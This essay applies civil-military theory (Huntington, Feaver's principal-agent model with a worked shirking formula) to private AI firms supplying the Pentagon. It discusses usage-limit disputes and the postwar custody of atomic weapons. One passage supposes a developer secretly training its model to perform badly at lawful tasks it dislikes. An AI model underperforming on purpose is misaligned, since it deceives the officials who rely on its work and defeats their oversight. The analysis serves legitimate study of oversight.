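# Civilian control of military AI when the expertise sits in private firms

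## Civilian control of expert soldiers, and why AI developers complicate it

Civilian control of the military is the rule that political leaders accountable to the public, not soldiers or suppliers, decide on the use of force. In the United States those leaders are the president, the defense secretary and Congress. The rule has held in the most basic sense, since no American general has ever mounted a coup. Political scientists have still argued about it for decades, mainly because the people who give the orders usually know much less about war than the people who carry them out. Military use of general-purpose AI adds another group, the engineers at private firms who build the models and know things that neither the politicians nor the officers do.

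The problem of civilian control is far older than AI. A country that fears its neighbours raises an army, and an army strong enough to beat them is also strong enough to take over the country. Peter Feaver gave this problem its academic name in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996). The Ashbrook Center's *Huntington's The Soldier and the State at Fifty* (2007) notes how much it occupied the American founders. Coups are only the extreme case. In a 2021 article that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn observe that American civilian control has never broken, yet nearly every defense secretary since James Forrestal in the 1940s has taken office worried that the military had gained too much influence under the previous one.

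### Huntington's bargain

American officers still learn the account of civilian control in Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington began by claiming that a modern officer corps is a profession, like medicine and law, and that a profession has three marks: expertise, responsibility and corporateness. An officer's expertise is "the management of violence", which means organising, planning and directing armed force, and takes a career to learn. On this view, skill with a rifle alone is only a craft. Responsibility means that the professional serves a client, society, which cannot do without the service, and that money cannot be the main reason for providing it. Someone who sells the same skill to the highest bidder is a mercenary. Corporateness is the members' sense of belonging to a body, separate from laymen, that sets its own standards and decides who may join and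 who must leave.

Huntington wanted a form of civilian control that would keep those marks intact. He preferred objective civilian control, in which politicians set the goals and leave a politically neutral profession to run military matters. In Feaver and Kohn's summary, civilians choose whom to fight and when, how much to spend, which weapons to buy and what policies govern the forces, while officers decide how to fight. Huntington rejected subjective civilian control, in which one civilian group, such as a party or social class, makes the military share its outlook. Civilians never rule as a single body, so one faction would gain control of the army at the expense of others. He also thought that officers who had to defer to politicians on military questions would fight badly.

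Huntington argues that autonomy makes officers obedient by shaping how they see themselves. Officers with a domain of their own put their ambition into mastering it, come to see politics as other people's work, and will then serve whichever government holds legitimate authority. According to Classics of Strategy's review of his book *The Soldier and the State*, the idea is appealing because the same autonomy makes the military weaker in politics and better at defending the country, so a state need not accept defeats abroad to be safe from its own army. The review also reports that Huntington counts a military that does not obey as unprofessional, a troubling step because it lets him dismiss almost any counterexample.

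Huntington asked for strict neutrality. Risa Brooks, a political scientist who examined these norms in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), reads the ban as covering party politics, public advocacy of military policies, and even an officer's own thinking about how politics might affect a strategy. Brooks also notes that Huntington's book found little agreement at first. Some readers thought its praise of Prussia glorified militarism. Huntington had taken a side in an older American debate. He agreed with followers of General Emory Upton, who wanted a standing professional force on the Prussian model, rather than followers of General John Palmer, who trusted citizen-soldiers with close ties to the society they came from. Six decades of military education have made Upton's view seem natural.

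### Feaver's armed servants

Huntington attributes officers' obedience to their professional identity. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver instead treats it as a strategic choice that depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

He took his framework from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it. Marie Harnly's *More Isn't Always Better* (2024), an Air Force officer's study that applies the theory, compares the government to a homeowner who hires an electrician. The homeowner cannot tell beforehand whether the electrician is as good as he claims (economists call this adverse selection), or afterwards whether the repair was necessary (moral hazard). Both problems occur in defense. The Air Force, the Navy and the Coast Guard each promote their own search-and-rescue abilities when the government has to choose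 among them, and the people who write budget requests know better than those who read them what the money is for. Combat is even harder to judge because it happens far away and information about it is often classified. It also puts the agent's life at risk, which gives officers a reason to depart from their instructions that civilians do not share.

In Feaver's terms, an agent works when it does what the principal wants and shirks when it follows its own preferences instead. The word "shirking" is misleading because it suggests laziness. By this definition, even a general who puts in eighteen-hour days on behalf of a policy the president has rejected is shirking.

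Civilians find out what officers are doing by monitoring them. Light monitoring means narrowing the task they hand over, choosing generals carefully, and relying on newspapers or rival services to report problems. Heavier monitoring means sending auditors and inspectors, demanding regular reports, and ultimately taking the decision back. Heavy monitoring takes civilians' time, annoys officers, who highly value their autonomy, and can spoil good work when the overseer knows less than the person doing it. So how much monitoring makes sense depends on how much the two sides' preferences differ. Civilians can punish officers by tightening supervision, cutting a programme, or forcing them into early retirement or dismissing them, and they can reward good behaviour with more autonomy.

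Feaver's leading example of shirking comes from the 1990s. Bill Clinton took office in 1993 having promised to let gay people serve openly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, under General Colin Powell, opposed the change publicly and found allies in Congress, and Clinton settled for the compromise known as "don't ask, don't tell". The chiefs could properly advise against the policy in private, but they shirked, in Feaver's sense, by working to defeat it after the president had made his wishes plain. *Tradition Abandoned*, an essay in The National Interest on the civil-military quarrels of those years, describes other symptoms, including serving officers' open disrespect towards Clinton and the chiefs' habit, most pronounced under Powell, of narrowing or vetoing policy options in advance. In Feaver's explanation, which does not depend on anyone's bad character, the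 end of the Cold War had widened the gap between what civilians and officers wanted, and a president with no military service was poorly placed to punish one of the most admired generals in the country.

The chiefs also benefited from having two principals, the president and Congress. Scholars in this tradition generally expect an agent to gain freedom of action when its principals disagree, because it can play one against the other. Harnly's cases suggest that this does not always work. Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring its A-10 attack aircraft, although the Obama administration supported the retirement. The Air Force also lost its fight to keep control of space operations, even though Congress resisted a separate Space Force for two years.

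Feaver counts officers' resistance as shirking because civilians wanted something else, whether or not their choice was wise. Feaver and Kohn ground this in the electorate, the ultimate principal. Civilians are in charge because voters and the Constitution put them there, however good or bad their judgement is, and they have "a right to be wrong". In return, officers get a hearing, including the right and the duty to present options that the White House will hate.

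Feaver (2011) applied the principle to a decision he thought bad. Barack Obama had announced a timetable for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan that would cut into the next summer's fighting season. Feaver, who had served on George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, saw no military reason for the date and suspected that Obama had chosen it with the election in mind. He still held that Obama was within his rights and that it was up to the voters to correct him. He praised the commanders, who had offered the president options they did not want to carry out and were now obeying. Obedience is a lot to ask of an officer who believes that people will die because of a mistake, but the principle is meant to bind in such cases.

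### Whether politics and war can be kept apart

Huntington's bargain depends on separating political questions from military ones, and his critics say the two cannot be cleanly separated. The sociologist Morris Janowitz argued in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that nuclear weapons and limited wars had given small military acts large political consequences, and that officers were coming to resemble civilian managers anyway. He wanted the military to stay close to the values of civilian society, whereas Huntington wanted it kept apart. Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) challenges the separation in wartime, where Huntington's case should be strongest. Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion all won their wars while questioning and overruling their generals on matters that the bargain reserves for soldiers.

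Cohen called Huntington's view the "normal" theory, but The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) argues that it is not all that normal and may have matched American practice in only a few cases. Feaver's evidence from the Cold War points the same way. As the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises that evidence, civilians habitually intruded into military business and the officer corps grew more political, yet the United States won the Cold War, which Huntington had thought would require objective control.

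Brooks gives an example of how belief in a line between civilian and military responsibilities affects the advice officers give. In the 2009 review of Afghanistan strategy, General Stanley McChrystal pressed for a large counterinsurgency campaign, although Obama had the narrower aim of stopping foreign terrorists from attacking the United States. Ten years later, McChrystal said that the war was the civilian leadership's responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops to reach his operational objectives. An officer who thinks this way can do his own job well and never ask whether it serves the president's purpose.

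Defenders of Huntington mostly give up the clean line but keep the rest of his theory. *Democracy at Arms* argues that his best insights (the distinction between civilian and soldier, the soldier's subordination and the importance of professionalism) do not depend on the weak parts of his model. Others criticize Cohen's evidence. *Being Wrong* (2011), a Duck of Minerva blog post by an admirer of Cohen's book, objects that he chose no case in which a civilian overrode good military advice, as Donald Rumsfeld did when he cut the force that invaded Iraq, and that Churchill was also behind Gallipoli. A Hoover Institution essay argues that officers should have spoken up, or even left the service, over civilians' bad plans for occupying Iraq. Feaver calls the two camps "professional supremacists", who worry that civilians ignore generals, and "civilian supremacists", who worry that civilians fail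 to direct them.

The critics seem right that no fixed boundary separates the two kinds of question, but it doesn't follow that anyone may draw one. Feaver and Kohn have the better formulation, that the line is wherever civilian leaders say it is at a given time. On this view, the issue is who has the authority to sort the questions. Many soldiers do not accept this view. Mara Karlin's *The Inheritance* (2022), which the National Defense University's reader excerpts, cites a 2020 survey in which nearly 70 percent of veterans of the wars since 2001 agreed that civilians who have not been to war should not question those who have.

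### The developer as a third party

All of this theory concerns two parties, the civilian authorities and the armed forces. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a chain in which the public delegates authority to a government, and the government delegates the use of force to the military. A developer, meaning a private firm that builds AI models or AI software the armed forces use, is a third party. Civilian appointees approve its contracts and officers use its product, but neither group can see much of how the product works.

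Militaries have long bought from private arms makers without this kind of trouble. Peter Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* fairly summarizes the Pentagon's argument that Raytheon does not tell it which targets to hit with its missiles, nor Lockheed Martin which missions to fly. On this view, if every contractor could veto particular uses, private firms would be making decisions that belong to elected leaders. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a missile does roughly the same thing after delivery as it did in testing, while a developer can keep changing a model and can set usage limits, which forbid certain uses through a contract, a policy or the model's training. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the result as a supplier's power to alter a military's practical choices by setting policies, updating the model or withdrawing its service.

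The Pentagon already depends on such firms. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified settings until early 2026. By May the list had grown to eight companies, with Oracle added last, according to a Fudan University analysis that relies on the trade outlet Breaking Defense. The Pentagon now has more choice, but the models still come from private suppliers. It buys access, while training, testing and further development stay with the companies, according to an April opinion article in Fortune. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models, months after a dispute over usage limits had led the government to drop the company. They attribute the dependence to a decades-long shift towards private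 suppliers of military technology.

For most of these firms, defense is a small part of the business. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, and Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* compares that with projected revenue of $18 billion for 2026. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount in a single year, it would have been about 1 percent of that revenue.

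AI developers have expertise, Huntington's first criterion for a profession, but not in the management of violence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that AI companies lack classified threat intelligence and a working grasp of military principles such as proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, while the government lacks the companies' understanding of how AI fails. Huntington (1963) had already noticed technology straining the military profession, writing in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* that it had made the management of violence more skilled and complex. But he was writing about a skill that officers would have to master, and officers today are unlikely to master the internals of a large language model.

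In War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, Brooks expected that distinctively military knowledge may shrink relative to that of commercial firms, and that some officers may fight to protect their area of expertise. Brooks also expected officers who rely on AI to have new ways to shirk, because civilians will find it harder to challenge a recommendation that nobody can fully explain. If a defense secretary asks whether a targeting system can tell fighters from farmers, the general may have to ask the firm. The answer then comes back through two sets of experts, each with its own reasons to sound confident.

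Responsibility, as Huntington meant it, is the mark that developers most clearly lack. An officer has one client, while a company answers to investors and to customers around the world, and may stop serving any of them. CNAS writes that a company with "zero accountability for protecting the nation" should not add restrictions beyond those that Congress and the courts have set. I think the charge is fair as far as formal accountability goes.

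This leaves open whether a firm can have scruples that deserve a hearing. Anthropic defended its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as a duty to the public, and a doctor who refuses a patient's harmful request appeals to a similar duty. But a licensing board and a body of medical ethics support the doctor's refusal, whereas the company relies on its own policy, which its managers can rewrite.

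AI engineers show only traces of corporateness. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits, employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter supporting those limits and urging their own companies to refuse the same demands. That looks like the start of a shared professional ethic across rival firms, but it did not bind the firms. The Pentagon later signed deals with other AI companies that, according to Toh and Mullins, appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. No professional body admits AI engineers to practice or expels them from it. The engineers and the Pentagon also lack a common language. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes one side talking of command, law and sovereignty and the other of alignment,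 misuse and technical uncertainty, with each taking the other's vocabulary as a sign of bad faith.

Huntington's bargain offers autonomy in return for neutrality, which suits people whose whole career lies inside the military. It gives the government little hold over AI developers, who lack the marks of a profession and already have autonomy. Feaver's theory applies more easily, since it needs only a principal, an agent and a gap in knowledge, but it also has a weak point here. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes that the standard model assumes the principal holds the bargaining power, and that outside vendors and standardised tools erode it. Harry Truman could end General Douglas MacArthur's military career by dismissing him in 1951 because only one employer in the country hires generals. A developer that loses the Pentagon's business keeps its other customers, so the government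 has to reach beyond the contract to hurt it. In 2026 it did so with a supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that lets it exclude a supplier from defense systems on security grounds.

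## Delegation, monitoring and shirking with three parties

Whether a government must go beyond the contract to control a firm depends on how much of the firm's work it can see and how readily it will act on what it sees. In Feaver's theory, officers weigh the same two factors when deciding whether to follow civilian wishes. Writing that decision as a formula makes it easier to see how a developer differs from an army.

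### When it pays to work

As Sulmasy and Yoo (2007) explain Feaver's condition in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, officers follow civilian policy when they gain more from doing so than from following their own preferences, after subtracting the punishment they expect for shirking. The expected punishment is its size multiplied by the chance that civilians discover the shirking and the chance that they then punish it. Resistance should therefore grow as the two sides' preferences move apart, as shirking gets harder to detect, and as punishment gets rarer or milder.

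In that version, only agents who shirk are punished. This is a fair simplification when a general publicly defies a president, but AI software often fails in ways that nobody intended. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* points out that developers may understand a system's goals without knowing in detail how it will behave in a new setting. When a model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, an overseer may struggle to tell whether the firm cut corners or was careful but unlucky.

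So the formula needs a term for mistakes. Let d be the chance that civilians detect shirking, e the chance that they mistake honest work for shirking, s the chance that they punish what they find, P the penalty, and G the agent's gain from shirking. An agent that shirks collects G and expects to lose d × s × P. An agent that works collects nothing extra and still expects to lose e × s × P. Working is the better choice when

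(d − e) × s × P > G

Only the difference between d and e matters, because an agent punished almost as often for honest work as for shirking has little reason to be honest. The figures below are illustrative and use arbitrary units, with G set at 2 throughout. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real firm.

| Situation | d | e | s | P | (d − e) × s × P | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
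| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | Works |
| The state loses its experts | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | Shirks |
| The state depends on the firm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | Shirks |

The two failures need different remedies. A state that has lost its experts can hire new ones, but hiring does not help a state that depends on the firm. Even flawless inspection, with d at 1 and e at 0, would bring the figure only to 2, which does not exceed the gain. A dependent state needs a second supplier, or a much larger penalty that it is willing to impose.

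In the 1990s, civilians detected shirking well but punished it weakly. According to Sulmasy and Yoo, civilians were monitoring the armed forces closely by the end of the decade and even picked bombing targets in the Kosovo campaign. Officers still resisted civilian policy, which Sulmasy and Yoo attribute partly to Clinton's political weakness. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare Powell's resistance to Clinton with MacArthur's to Truman to work out when civilians punish shirking at all. They chose these cases because hardly anyone doubts that both generals were insubordinate, so detection was not the obstacle in either case.

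Economists who study principals and agents tend to assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will automatically punish it. Baker (2007), in *Agency Theory*, credits Feaver with dropping that assumption, because soldiers have the guns and some coups began as a response to punishment. Feaver thinks civilians can punish officers only because officers accept their right to do so. Software companies don't threaten coups, but they have no tradition of accepting punishment, and they can sue. For developers, s therefore depends mostly on how badly the government needs the product and what a court will allow.

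### A firm that can leave

A developer can leave military work, whereas the Army cannot, even though its individual officers can resign. The formula has to include this option. Suppose the contract is worth 5 to the firm, and its outside option (what it would earn or keep if it left military work) is worth 4. An honest firm will stay only if the contract's value, minus the firm's expected loss from mistaken punishment, is at least 4. At the starting point that loss is 0.5, which leaves 4.5, so the firm stays.

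If the state loses its experts and d falls to 0.2, only a penalty above 40 deters shirking. At a penalty of 50, an honest firm expects to lose 2.5 to mistaken punishment. That leaves it with only 2.5 from the contract, so it goes elsewhere.

No smaller penalty solves the problem, because an honest firm leaves as soon as the penalty passes 20. Between 20 and 30, only firms that shirk do better by staying. At 25, for example, honest work is worth 3.75, less than the firm could get elsewhere, while shirking is worth 4.5, which is more. A government that punishes hard and inspects badly would therefore be left with the suppliers it least wants, a case of adverse selection.

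With the other values unchanged, it could pay more than 6 for the contract, which would allow a penalty that deters shirking without driving honest firms away. Raising d above 0.3 would do the same. It could also make fewer mistakes. Halving e to 0.05 would make penalties from about 27 to 40 workable, even though inspectors would still catch shirking only a fifth of the time. Greater resolve, meaning a higher s, does not affect whether a workable penalty exists, because it raises the expected penalty for honest and dishonest firms in the same proportion.

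The government could also make leaving more expensive. If a firm that left would lose 2 from its other business, its outside option would fall from 4 to 2. It would then accept penalties of up to 60, so a penalty of 50 would deter shirking without driving the firm away. Sanctions that harm a company's commercial business are attractive for this reason. But firms that have not yet signed can also see the risk, and may decide not to sign.

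### Who delegates to whom

*A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a chain of delegation from voters to government to armed forces. A developer can join this chain at two points. Civilian appointees can hire the developer directly, for instance through one agreement that covers the whole Pentagon, or a military command can buy a tool for its own staff. In the second case, the commander is both the civilians' agent and the firm's principal.

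Each extra link loses information. Suppose a command has bought the tool and its officers notice the firm's shirking six times in ten, as in the starting case, but pass on to civilians only half of their findings, both correct and mistaken. Civilians then have a d of 0.3 and an e of 0.05. The expected cost of shirking falls from 2.5 to 1.25, so the firm shirks even though officers usually notice. Officers might keep quiet because they chose the tool themselves, or because they and the firm both want something that the civilians do not.

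A third party can also add information. A developer that hosts a model may see how officers use it, and Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) allows that AI platforms may sometimes leave better records of an operation than fragmented intelligence processes do. Civilians with access to those records might learn things about their forces that generals would not volunteer.

Baker sets out Feaver's distinction between two goals civilians have for the military, and a developer could shirk on either. The functional goal is protection, meaning that the armed forces do what civilians ask with full effort and reasonable competence. The relational goal is that civilians keep the real decisions, including the decision about which matters to leave to soldiers. A firm could serve the functional goal very well by delivering an accurate model on time, but do badly on the relational one if its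 own policies determine which missions the model will support. Another firm could leave every decision to the Pentagon and deliver a model that does not work. Disputes over usage limits are mostly about the relational goal, so showing that the product is excellent does not settle them.

Feaver modelled a single civilian principal for simplicity, but a developer with a federal contract answers to both the president and Congress, much as officers do. Sulmasy and Yoo cite the political scientist Deborah Avant, who argues that British civilians control their forces more tightly than American civilians do because Britain's parliamentary system joins the executive to the legislature.

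Harnly's cases showed that divided principals do not reliably free the agent. The outcome depended on whether the president and Congress shared authority over the question or one held it alone, how much the decision affected particular places, and whether a robust coalition formed. By that reasoning, a developer should gain little from support in Congress when the dispute concerns something the Pentagon can settle by itself, such as the wording of its own contracts, unless Congress is ready to legislate. Harnly also found that the Air Force once wanted less autonomy in carrying out a policy. Some developers may feel the same way, since a statute on permissible uses would spare them from setting the limits themselves.

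With two principals, the same act can be shirking towards one and working for the other. At congressional hearings in 2006 on a bill for the military trial of terrorism suspects, the Marines' top uniformed lawyer, Brigadier General James Walker, said that defendants ought to see the evidence against them, while a Justice Department official defended the administration's plan to show some of it only to their lawyers. Sulmasy and Yoo treat the episode as friction between civilians and their military agents. Yoo had worked on the administration's detainee policy as a Justice Department lawyer, so he was not a neutral observer. But the general was answering a committee of Congress, which is as much his principal as the president is. A developer that resists a demand from the Pentagon is likewise shirking towards the executive, but how Congress sees it depends on what Congress wants, which it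 often has not stated.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The value of d depends on how civilians monitor. The political scientists Matthew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named the main choices in a 1984 article on Congress's oversight of federal agencies. In a police patrol, the principal inspects the agent on its own initiative, through audits, required reports and hearings. With a fire alarm, it waits for third parties to complain and then investigates. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly come to prefer fire alarms, and that critics had mistaken this preference for neglect of oversight. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time and draw their attention to violations that someone objects to.

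Feaver applied both ideas to the armed forces. Besides newspapers and rival services, Baker mentions think tanks and draftees as sources of alarms. An AI company's engineers are roughly equivalent to draftees because they are civilians with loyalties outside the firm. Competing developers are roughly equivalent to rival services, and they understand the company's technology much better than most officials do.

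Patrols need inspectors who understand what they are inspecting, so the loss of experts does great damage in the worked example. It may also lead to fewer patrols. Sulmasy and Yoo note that civilians will monitor intrusively only if they have a good chance of catching something and monitoring does not take too many resources. A department with few specialists therefore has less reason to patrol at all.

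Alarms may take less effort than direct monitoring, but they depend on someone outside the firm noticing a fault and knowing where it came from. Small Wars Journal distinguishes operational visibility, or what a system lets its users see, from process visibility, or what overseers can learn about how it produced its output. AI platforms may increase operational visibility while reducing process visibility. A reporter can establish that a strike hit the wrong building but be unable to learn whether the software, the data or the officer was at fault. Classification makes this worse by reducing the number of people who could notice a fault.

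Rival developers have a reason to complain because they want the contract. If officials believe every complaint, d and e both rise. With d at 0.9, e at 0.5, and the other values at the starting point, the left side of the formula is exactly 2 and the firm no longer has a reason to work. Even with alarms, the government therefore still needs in-house experts to decide which complaints are true.

Better monitoring also changes how the agent behaves in ways the formula leaves out. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected that as new technology let presidents watch operations more closely, commanders who saw their autonomy disappearing would bargain tacitly over how many resources the president committed to a crisis. Developers have less need to bargain tacitly, because a firm that expects close inspection can ask for a higher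 price or narrower duties before it signs a contract.

### Is a developer an agent at all?

The concept of shirking may apply to a developer that sells to the Pentagon as an ordinary vendor, as well as to people who have sworn an oath, because principal-agent theory began with commercial contracts. Scholars have since applied the theory to military contractors. *How Blackwater Takes Uncle Sam for a Ride* (Fahn and Hadjer 2014) formally models moral hazard in the hiring of private military and security companies, which had become indispensable in Afghanistan and Iraq.

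A better test is whether the seller keeps making choices after the sale that the buyer cannot see. If the Pentagon tests a fixed version of a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer is close to an ordinary vendor. If the firm hosts the model, updates it and filters the requests that reach it, the firm is an agent for the formula's purposes. One company could be in both positions under separate contracts.

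The vendor reading is right about refusals. An officer who resists a lawful order shirks, because he has already accepted the delegation. A firm that announces its usage limits before signing is telling the Pentagon what it is selling, and if the Pentagon signs anyway, the limits are part of the agreement. Declining to renew a contract isn't shirking either, because the firm is ending the relationship. A firm would be shirking if it accepted an "any lawful use" term, which lets the Pentagon use the model for anything the law allows, and then secretly trained the model to perform badly at lawful tasks the firm dislikes.

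Treating developers as vendors also assumes that the buyer can shop elsewhere. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, finds that closer oversight of the armed services has a mixed record at best and looks to competition as an alternative. The argument for competition also applies to developers, perhaps more strongly, since the government can replace a company more easily than an armed service. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends that militaries design their systems so that they can swap one model for another. In the formula, a credible replacement raises s but does less to raise d, because having more models to choose from doesn't give a buyer the expertise to judge them, although it could learn something by running them on the same problem and comparing the answers.

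Small Wars Journal offers a different description, epistemic delegation. Earlier arguments about contractors concerned the delegation of action, such as guarding a convoy or training an allied army. A firm whose software combines satellite images, drone feeds and ground reports into a single picture has taken on part of the job of perceiving and interpreting the war. The software filters and ranks this information, so some threats look urgent and others never reach the top of the screen. A commander who approves the third item on a list has made a real decision, but has probably not considered the fortieth. Outsiders cannot easily inspect how the software made the list, and once a staff relies on the software, removing it hurts the mission.

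Two of these mechanisms fit the formula directly, since opacity lowers d and dependence lowers s. Filtering and ranking fit less well, because the firm may have no preference about which target comes first, and its engineers may have chosen the weights for speed or tidiness. The gain from shirking is zero in that case, so the firm counts as working under the formula. Yet a decision that civilians thought they had left to officers now depends partly on a design choice that neither group knows about. Penalties do not help with this problem. Small Wars Journal proposes stricter requirements for systems that come closer to targeting, logs from which authorities can reconstruct an output, and clear rules on who may overrule the system.

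The article is stronger on how the mechanism works than on how large its effect is. Its main case is the data-analysis company Palantir's work in Ukraine, drawn from published reporting, and it gives no instance in which a ranking changed what a commander did. Human staffs have always filtered what generals see, but the filter now belongs to a company, while the state, as *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* emphasises, remains legally accountable for what follows.

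In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, the law professor Rosa Brooks (2025; not the political scientist Risa Brooks) raises the more basic objection that the whole field may be looking in the wrong place. Its scholars worry about the military because they assume that only the military can coerce people on a mass scale. That was roughly true in 1787. Today, Brooks argues, cyberattacks, disinformation and control of essential networks can coerce whole populations, and private individuals have access to all of them. One of her examples is Elon Musk, who declined to provide his Starlink satellite internet service in Crimea for a planned Ukrainian attack. Another is the Department of Government Efficiency, the team Musk led in early 2025, which used its access to payroll and personnel systems to freeze spending and remove staff across the government without force.

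Only some of her examples count against the agency account. Starlink is close to a textbook case of a supplier whose preferences differ from those of a user with no good substitute, and the formula explains it well. The Department of Government Efficiency is a harder case because its team had the president's authority and was doing what he wanted, which the formula counts as working rather than shirking. Brooks makes the related point that using contractors often lets the executive branch avoid checks by Congress and the courts. In such cases democratic control fails even though the agent obeys.

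The formula takes the principal's wishes as given, so it cannot reveal abuse by the principal. Brooks notes that by 2025 civilians were firmly in control of the American military, after Donald Trump had dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and several other senior officers. She did not find this reassuring, though she still calls civil-military relations an important field. Her objection matters most when a developer and the executive agree, because neither then has much reason to raise an alarm, and Congress, the courts or the press must find out what they have agreed.

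## Nuclear weapons and the contractor-run laboratories after 1945

Congress faced an earlier version of this problem in 1946. Hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, knew how to make one, and many of those who did worked for universities and companies under contract. Congress put nearly everything the experts worked with under state ownership, but contractors continued to employ the experts.

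### Ownership under the Atomic Energy Act

The first atomic energy bill would have let serving officers sit on the governing board and run its daily business. The Pentagon's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) quotes a 1948 article by Byron Miller, who wrote that many scientists associated military control with arbitrary decisions and an "intellectual gap" that officers had little interest in bridging. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, objected to leaving the bombs in civilian custody. He lost, and Truman signed a different bill on 1 August 1946.

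The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent and who could hold no other job. The commission took over the existing bombs, along with the drawings and technical information behind them. It owned all the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that make a nuclear explosion possible) and every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. The act banned private ownership of either. It also banned patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons and revoked existing ones, with compensation.

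Companies could still run the Atomic Energy Commission's plants, but they had to file reports, accept frequent inspections and get permission before subcontracting. Their employees could not see secret data until the FBI had investigated them. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

The commission had to keep the armed forces' liaison committee fully informed, and the service secretaries could take disagreements to the president. Congress had its own joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with the power to hire technical experts. The president had to approve weapons production at least once a year, and only he could order the commission to hand bombs to the military. In the terms of principal-agent theory, Congress had set up "police patrol" oversight, or routine monitoring, and funded inspectors who could understand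 the work.

### How the armed forces got the bombs

Custody meant storing, guarding, inspecting and repairing finished weapons, but not deciding to use them. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent teams ready to assemble them.

The services wanted custody of the bombs anyway. In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's atomic weapons organisation, argued that a single chain of command should run from the president to the units that would fight, and that no function should have "two masters". He also said that men could not rely on a weapon in battle unless they had handled and repaired it. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that the specialists who inspected them also found ways to improve them.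 James Forrestal, the first defense secretary, presented the services' case to Truman that July, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Truman refused, partly because he thought custody and weapons research belonged together.

Bradbury's objection was about competence, so it weakened as the military learned. By 1950 the services had about 1,500 trained people, who were already doing most of the inspection and maintenance under the commission's supervision. At one storage site, the commission had eleven employees and the military about 500. The commission could not have done the work alone and had no plan to. In 1951 at least one commissioner considered civilian custody "an empty concept", according to the Pentagon's history. The bombs then passed to the armed forces in stages:

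| Year | President | What the armed forces received |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Truman | Non-nuclear bomb parts for Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers |
| 1951 | Truman | A small number of nuclear components, kept on Guam |
| 1953 | Eisenhower | More nuclear components, to match the parts already at sea and at some overseas bases |
| 1955 | Eisenhower | Some thermonuclear weapons, but not custody of any above 600 kilotons |
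| 1959 | Eisenhower | Every weapon at military bases and on ships, bringing the military's share to about 82 percent of the stockpile |
| 1967 | Johnson | The remainder |

In 1955 Eisenhower wanted the largest weapons to stay in civilian custody even when they were on military bases and ships. The threshold was 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The commission therefore stationed civilian custodians with these weapons. This proved impractical at sea, and in 1956 the commission began appointing the commanders of those ships and bases as its custodians. Ship captains then held the bombs on the commission's behalf, with none of its own staff aboard. The commission's chairman proposed the last transfer, noting that it would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year.

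This was mostly because of the need for speed. A practice alert in June 1955 had revealed serious delays in getting weapons released from the commission, and by the 1960s warheads sat on missiles that crews had to be able to fire within minutes. The armed forces still needed the president's authority to use the weapons they held, though he could delegate it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Eisenhower delegated some of it in 1956, when he gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States.

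### Assertive and delegative control

*Guarding the Guardians* (Feaver 1992) distinguishes between assertive and delegative control of nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, civilians keep a direct hold on the weapons, for example by storing them with a separate agency or fitting them with locks. Under delegative control, civilians give officers the weapons and some discretion, and rely on them to obey. The United States was close to fully assertive control in 1948 and had moved far towards delegative control by 1959.

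Neither kind of control is simply better, because civilians want two things that conflict. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* summarises Feaver's always/never dilemma, in which weapons should always fire when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. A bomb in a civilian vault is very unlikely to go off without permission, but it may also be unavailable after a surprise attack. Countries therefore move back and forth between the two kinds of control, depending on how urgent they think retaliation would be. In Senate testimony, Feaver (2017) warned that there are no simple fixes, and that a change's side effects may become clear only after people have thoroughly exercised the system.

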